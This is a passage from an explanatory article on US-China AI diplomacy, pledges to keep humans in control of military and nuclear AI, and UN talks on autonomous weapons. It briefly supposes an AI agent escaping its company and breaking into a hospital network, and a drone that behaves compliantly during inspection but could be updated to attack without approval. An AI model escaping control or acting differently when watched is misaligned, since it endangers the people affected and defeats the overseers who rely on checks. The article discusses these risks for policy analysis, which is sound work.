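Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, though there are a few signs that this may be changing. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to change course but did not propose a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for one, along with an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA.

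### What have governments agreed so far?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from a White House statement, and the official Chinese summary made the same point. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything involving both nuclear arms and AI. They set up no way to verify the commitment, which would be very hard to do because each side would have to show the other how it orders a nuclear launch.

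Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry referred to AI rather than superintelligence, and said of the American name only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

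In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on an AI dialogue with China had begun. He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Those methods could later help inspectors decide whether a model breaks a treaty, although neither government has proposed such a treaty.

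The incident channel might be useful sooner. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack. Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, but only if the company told it what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that present relations allow.

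Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version might rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

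Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides kept to it, human involvement might not achieve much, since people were involved at every stage of the strike on the school at Minab.

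Even if nobody can check them, such pledges can help a little in a trust dilemma by making each side more confident that the other will hold back, but they change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman consider public promises a weak form of commitment. They put more weight on verification because they think no realistic promise could be decisive when a state's survival is at stake. None of the pledges so far limits the development of AGI, and Bessent made clear that the competition for AI supremacy would continue.

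Other countries have a say in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva in 2014 under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control by the same year. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a result. Checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone that waits for a person's approval during an inspection might need only a software update to attack without it.
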